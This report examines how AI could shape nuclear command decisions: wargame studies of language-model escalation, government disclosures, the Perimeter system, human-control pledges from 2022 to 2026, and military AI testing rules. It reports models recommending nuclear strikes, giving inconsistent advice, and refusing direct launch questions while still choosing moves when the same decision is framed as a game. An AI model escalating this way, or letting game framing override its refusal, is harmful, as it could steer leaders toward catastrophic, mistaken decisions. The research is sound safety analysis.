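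Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than the others, in 58 per cent.

The rate of less than 2 per cent is a share of decisions, while Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, so the two figures can be consistent. A fairly low rate per decision can add up to a very high rate per crisis if the crisis goes on long enough. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would contain at least one. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or higher in at most 11 per cent of its moves. With an independent 11 per cent chance per choice, 97 per cent of games would contain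 at least one strike.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Each model received every question five times, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

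Language can also affect a model's advice. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models received the same history of nine rounds between two fictional countries and chose a move for the tenth. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English, as Jensen and colleagues report. No government would want its advice on nuclear war to depend on the language or the order of a list. Advice that changes when the question is repeated is also of little use to a leader who has time to ask only once.

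### What a simulated launch can show about a real one

A model in a wargame may respond more to the rules of the game than to the human toll of nuclear war. In Payne's games, players could win by escalating to gain territory, and millions of deaths did not affect the score. The players' written reasoning refers to turn numbers and final rounds, which shows that they treated the crisis as a game. Touchent provides more direct evidence that this framing matters. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was part of an academic game.

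This makes the games weaker predictions of what a model would do if it controlled real weapons, but it is less reassuring about models used as advisers. Military planners often compare numbered options in imaginary scenarios, so a real request for advice could look very much like a game. A model that refuses to discuss a launch when asked directly might still rank one highly in a planning exercise.

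Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, make the broader objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that a game between language models provides evidence about language models and almost none about how human leaders would behave. Human wargames are meant to show how people think under pressure, and much of their value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they ignored and why.

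Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and far less of it explains how to accept defeat or stop a war that has turned nuclear. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain. Payne suggests another, that models lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

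Human players also know that nobody will die. Three of the 34 people in the thesis who had no AI adviser launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike on weak evidence, while no leader is known to have launched on any of the real false alarms. The rates from human experiments are therefore no better as forecasts than those from models. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because everyone in an experiment knows that the crisis isn't real. The thesis therefore supports the claim that a reliable adviser makes people less critical more strongly than it supports a forecast that a third of officers would launch.

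No state has said that it would let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. The realistic danger is that a model shapes the choices a leader sees. Existing experiments test parts of that process separately. Some show models giving aggressive or unstable advice, and others show people accepting bad advice from a machine. The two rates can't be multiplied to estimate the overall risk, because the models in the games were not reacting to false alarms from real sensors and the people in the surveys were not nuclear commanders. A closer test would give experienced officers a current model's advice during a realistic exercise, include a false warning without telling them, and compare their decisions with those of officers who had a human adviser.

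## What governments disclose and promise about AI in nuclear command

Governments keep most of their use of AI in nuclear command secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI already shapes the options a leader would see. Their promises of human control are easier to examine because most of the wording is public.

### What each nuclear state has disclosed

The United States has disclosed the most, though only in general terms. In January 2025, Breaking Defense described nuclear command and control as still off-limits to AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, was telling Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Correll said that they helped staff interpret vast streams of data. This does not establish that they help judge missile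 warnings, because the command also does much planning and intelligence work. Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. Software meant for conventional operations could then affect nuclear ones.

Former officials have been more specific about the role they want AI to have in nuclear command than about its current role. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI has to be "throughout" the American nuclear command system, especially in early warning, and should be excluded only from the decision to use the weapons. Pranay Vaddi said that no American nuclear delivery system is autonomous today.

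Britain has published detailed rules for military AI but little about its use in nuclear command. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists the organisations that have appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, including the company that makes British warheads and the agency that procures submarines. France has promised human control without describing any system, and has recently stopped publishing even an upper limit on the size of its arsenal, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy.

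Russia told other governments in a spring 2026 report that its president decides on nuclear use and that human judgement remains decisive. It also argued that more transparency does not automatically reduce danger. China's position, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), is that openness about intentions and policies matters most. China therefore points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which contains no information about its computers.

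India and Pakistan have each named the body that would authorise nuclear use but have said little about the software that informs its decisions. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under orders written in advance.

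Governments have a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy, because an enemy that knew how warning software worked could find ways to deceive it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the safeguards work. Kimball suggests a compromise in which nuclear states would report regularly to a standing group of government experts.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union brought its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, into service in 1985 to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, later described the steps it would follow.

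First, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and tremors. If they found such signs, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links worked, commanders were probably alive, so the decision stayed with them. If the links had failed, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. That crew could fire "command rockets", which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

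Perimeter automated the search for explosions, the test of communications and the delivery of the order. Leaders still had to activate the system, and the crew still had to fire the rockets. Accounts differ on how free the crew would have been to refuse.

A false satellite warning like the one Stanislav Petrov saw in 1983 could not have met Perimeter's conditions, because they required explosions. An accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure during a crisis might have met them, and then only the crew could have stopped a launch. Yarynich argued that the system made a mistaken launch less likely overall, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible. That argument depends on leaders trusting the system enough to wait.

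Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said in 2011 that the Perimeter nuclear launch system was still operational. Russia has not disclosed what now triggers it or whether engineers have added any AI. The original system was rule-based, which shows that a state can automate much of a nuclear launch without machine learning.

### The promises, 2022 to 2026

When McGuire suggested in 2021 that the United States rule out AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, Pentagon staff found the idea odd. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, nevertheless committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year.

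The word "informing" extends this promise beyond the launch itself to earlier steps, such as assessing a warning and briefing the president.

Later attempts to spread the commitment had mixed results. The State Department put it in the 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, but Kimball notes that the current version omits it. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 countries at a 2024 summit in Seoul accepted similar wording, but China did not.

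Two months later, on 16 November 2024, China accepted a narrower statement, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting echoed this, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Vaddi, who was then in the White House, considers the matching statements a success but would not call them an agreement. They cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which that decision is based.

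In 2024, the US Congress also made it American policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That rules out a system that carries out a launch decision with no human involved, but not one that gives the president misleading information beforehand.

On 1 December 2025, UN General Assembly member states went further in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), where they demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. They urged nuclear states to publish policies under which AI would never initiate a decision on nuclear use. They also listed malfunctions, hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times as possible causes of accidental or unintended use, which is very close to what the British focus groups feared.

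The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

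Three of those opponents had themselves promised human control in 2022, so they probably objected to something other than the principle. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said a broader resolution on military AI might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France were not among the five countries that opposed that broader resolution in committee, so their objection seems to have concerned nuclear weapons in particular, perhaps other states setting terms for how those weapons are commanded.

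### The treaty conference and the talks in Shenzhen

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commits them to pursue disarmament, met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it. Russia's statement about human judgement comes from its report to that conference, and Strategic Simplicity reported no known earlier Russian commitment of this kind. In its own report, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". This drops the phrase "all actions critical to" from the earlier wording. The change may have been made only for brevity, but on a strict reading, having one person somewhere in the process would now be enough.

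The first draft of the final document for the 11th NPT Review Conference called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), and several wanted it to explicitly cover decisions about using nuclear weapons. A revised draft also mentioned the risks of AI. Russia then called the reference to human control unnecessary, and the text was removed before the last draft.

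Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on human control, so the evidence for a joint strategy is thin. Keeping that language would have made no immediate difference, because the 2026 NPT Review Conference ended without an agreed document. Its president cited a dispute over a paragraph on Iran as a very important reason, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

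The latest promise is the broadest in subject and the least precise. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The narrower version might not cover an airstrike on one building.

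No written statement released after the talks contained Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026. China's account did include a general line that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin also signed up to a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), which doesn't mention any reference to AI in the declaration. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

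### What the promises leave uncovered

The table shows which steps of the error-to-war chain each promise covers.

| Promise | Steps covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Acceptance and nuclear use, since people must take part in informing leaders and carrying out orders | Those people may believe a wrong output |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Nuclear use | What leaders are told |
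| US law, 2024 | Nuclear use, after the president has decided | How the president reached the decision |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Error, acceptance and nuclear use | Not binding, and no nuclear weapons state voted for it |
| Russia, 2026 | Nuclear use, and possibly earlier steps | No detail on where people take part |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Use of force, including conventional force | No published text, and "involved" could mean a quick approval |

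All of these promises would help prevent a machine from launching nuclear weapons by itself. They would also apply to a nuclear response by any state that made them, but they would not help that state recognize that the first attack was a mistake. A president who launched on a false alarm after a full briefing by human officers would have kept every promise the United States has made. The American strike on the school at Minab would also have satisfied the Trump–Xi agreement, because by the Pentagon's account humans made the final decision.

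Kimball therefore calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. Kimball proposes, among other measures, keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from the authority to launch. This would stop a faulty program from firing a missile, but the president could still receive its wrong assessment by telephone.

### The case that existing safeguards cover the gap

Officials can reply that a president never relies on one computer, because independent sensors have to agree and trained officers question the result before anyone recommends a launch. Vaddi adds that decades of attention to safety have made false alarms and accidents like those of the Cold War much less likely, though not impossible.

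American officers caught the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 by checking them against other sensors, which supports part of this reply. Vaddi's own examples, warheads with less sensitive explosives and missiles without liquid fuel, are weaker evidence because they make an accidental explosion less likely but do not affect whether a warning is true.

The record from 1980 is also a poor guide if AI now merges the sources that officers compared then. Correll has said that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. No nuclear state has published how often its officers reject false warnings from current software in exercises.

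### Rules for testing military AI

Testing rules deal with error more directly than diplomatic promises. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires developers to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions and to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive largely doesn't cover software that only advises a commander, because it applies to weapons.

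The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to software that suggests courses of action as well as to autonomous systems. It includes a warning that believable but wrong outputs may mislead operators into poor decisions. Where AI gives advice, project teams should identify other sources of information and where they come from, so that they can judge how much the AI will influence the operator. A duty officer could then use those sources to check an AI's mistaken report that a fuel tanker was a missile launcher.

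The policy does not guarantee that anyone will check an AI system. It states that some AI applications may be unable to meet every requirement, in which case staff must assess and manage the extra risk. In October 2025, the ministry described its progress on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Its senior officers for responsible AI oversee governance but do not test or certify systems.

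### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers of AI can also try to limit its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the American government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Anthropic does not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle but argues that the technology is not ready. If McGuire is right, the company's objection to such weapons is mainly about the risk of error.

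The government was also worried about reliability. It argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

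Both concerns are plausible. A commander would not want a supplier to change a model's behaviour during a war, and a supplier may know better than a commander where its model fails. But neither the limits Anthropic wanted on weapons nor the government's freedom to ignore them would address the risk of a model summarising a missile warning for an officer, because the model would not be an autonomous weapon and a human would still make the decision.
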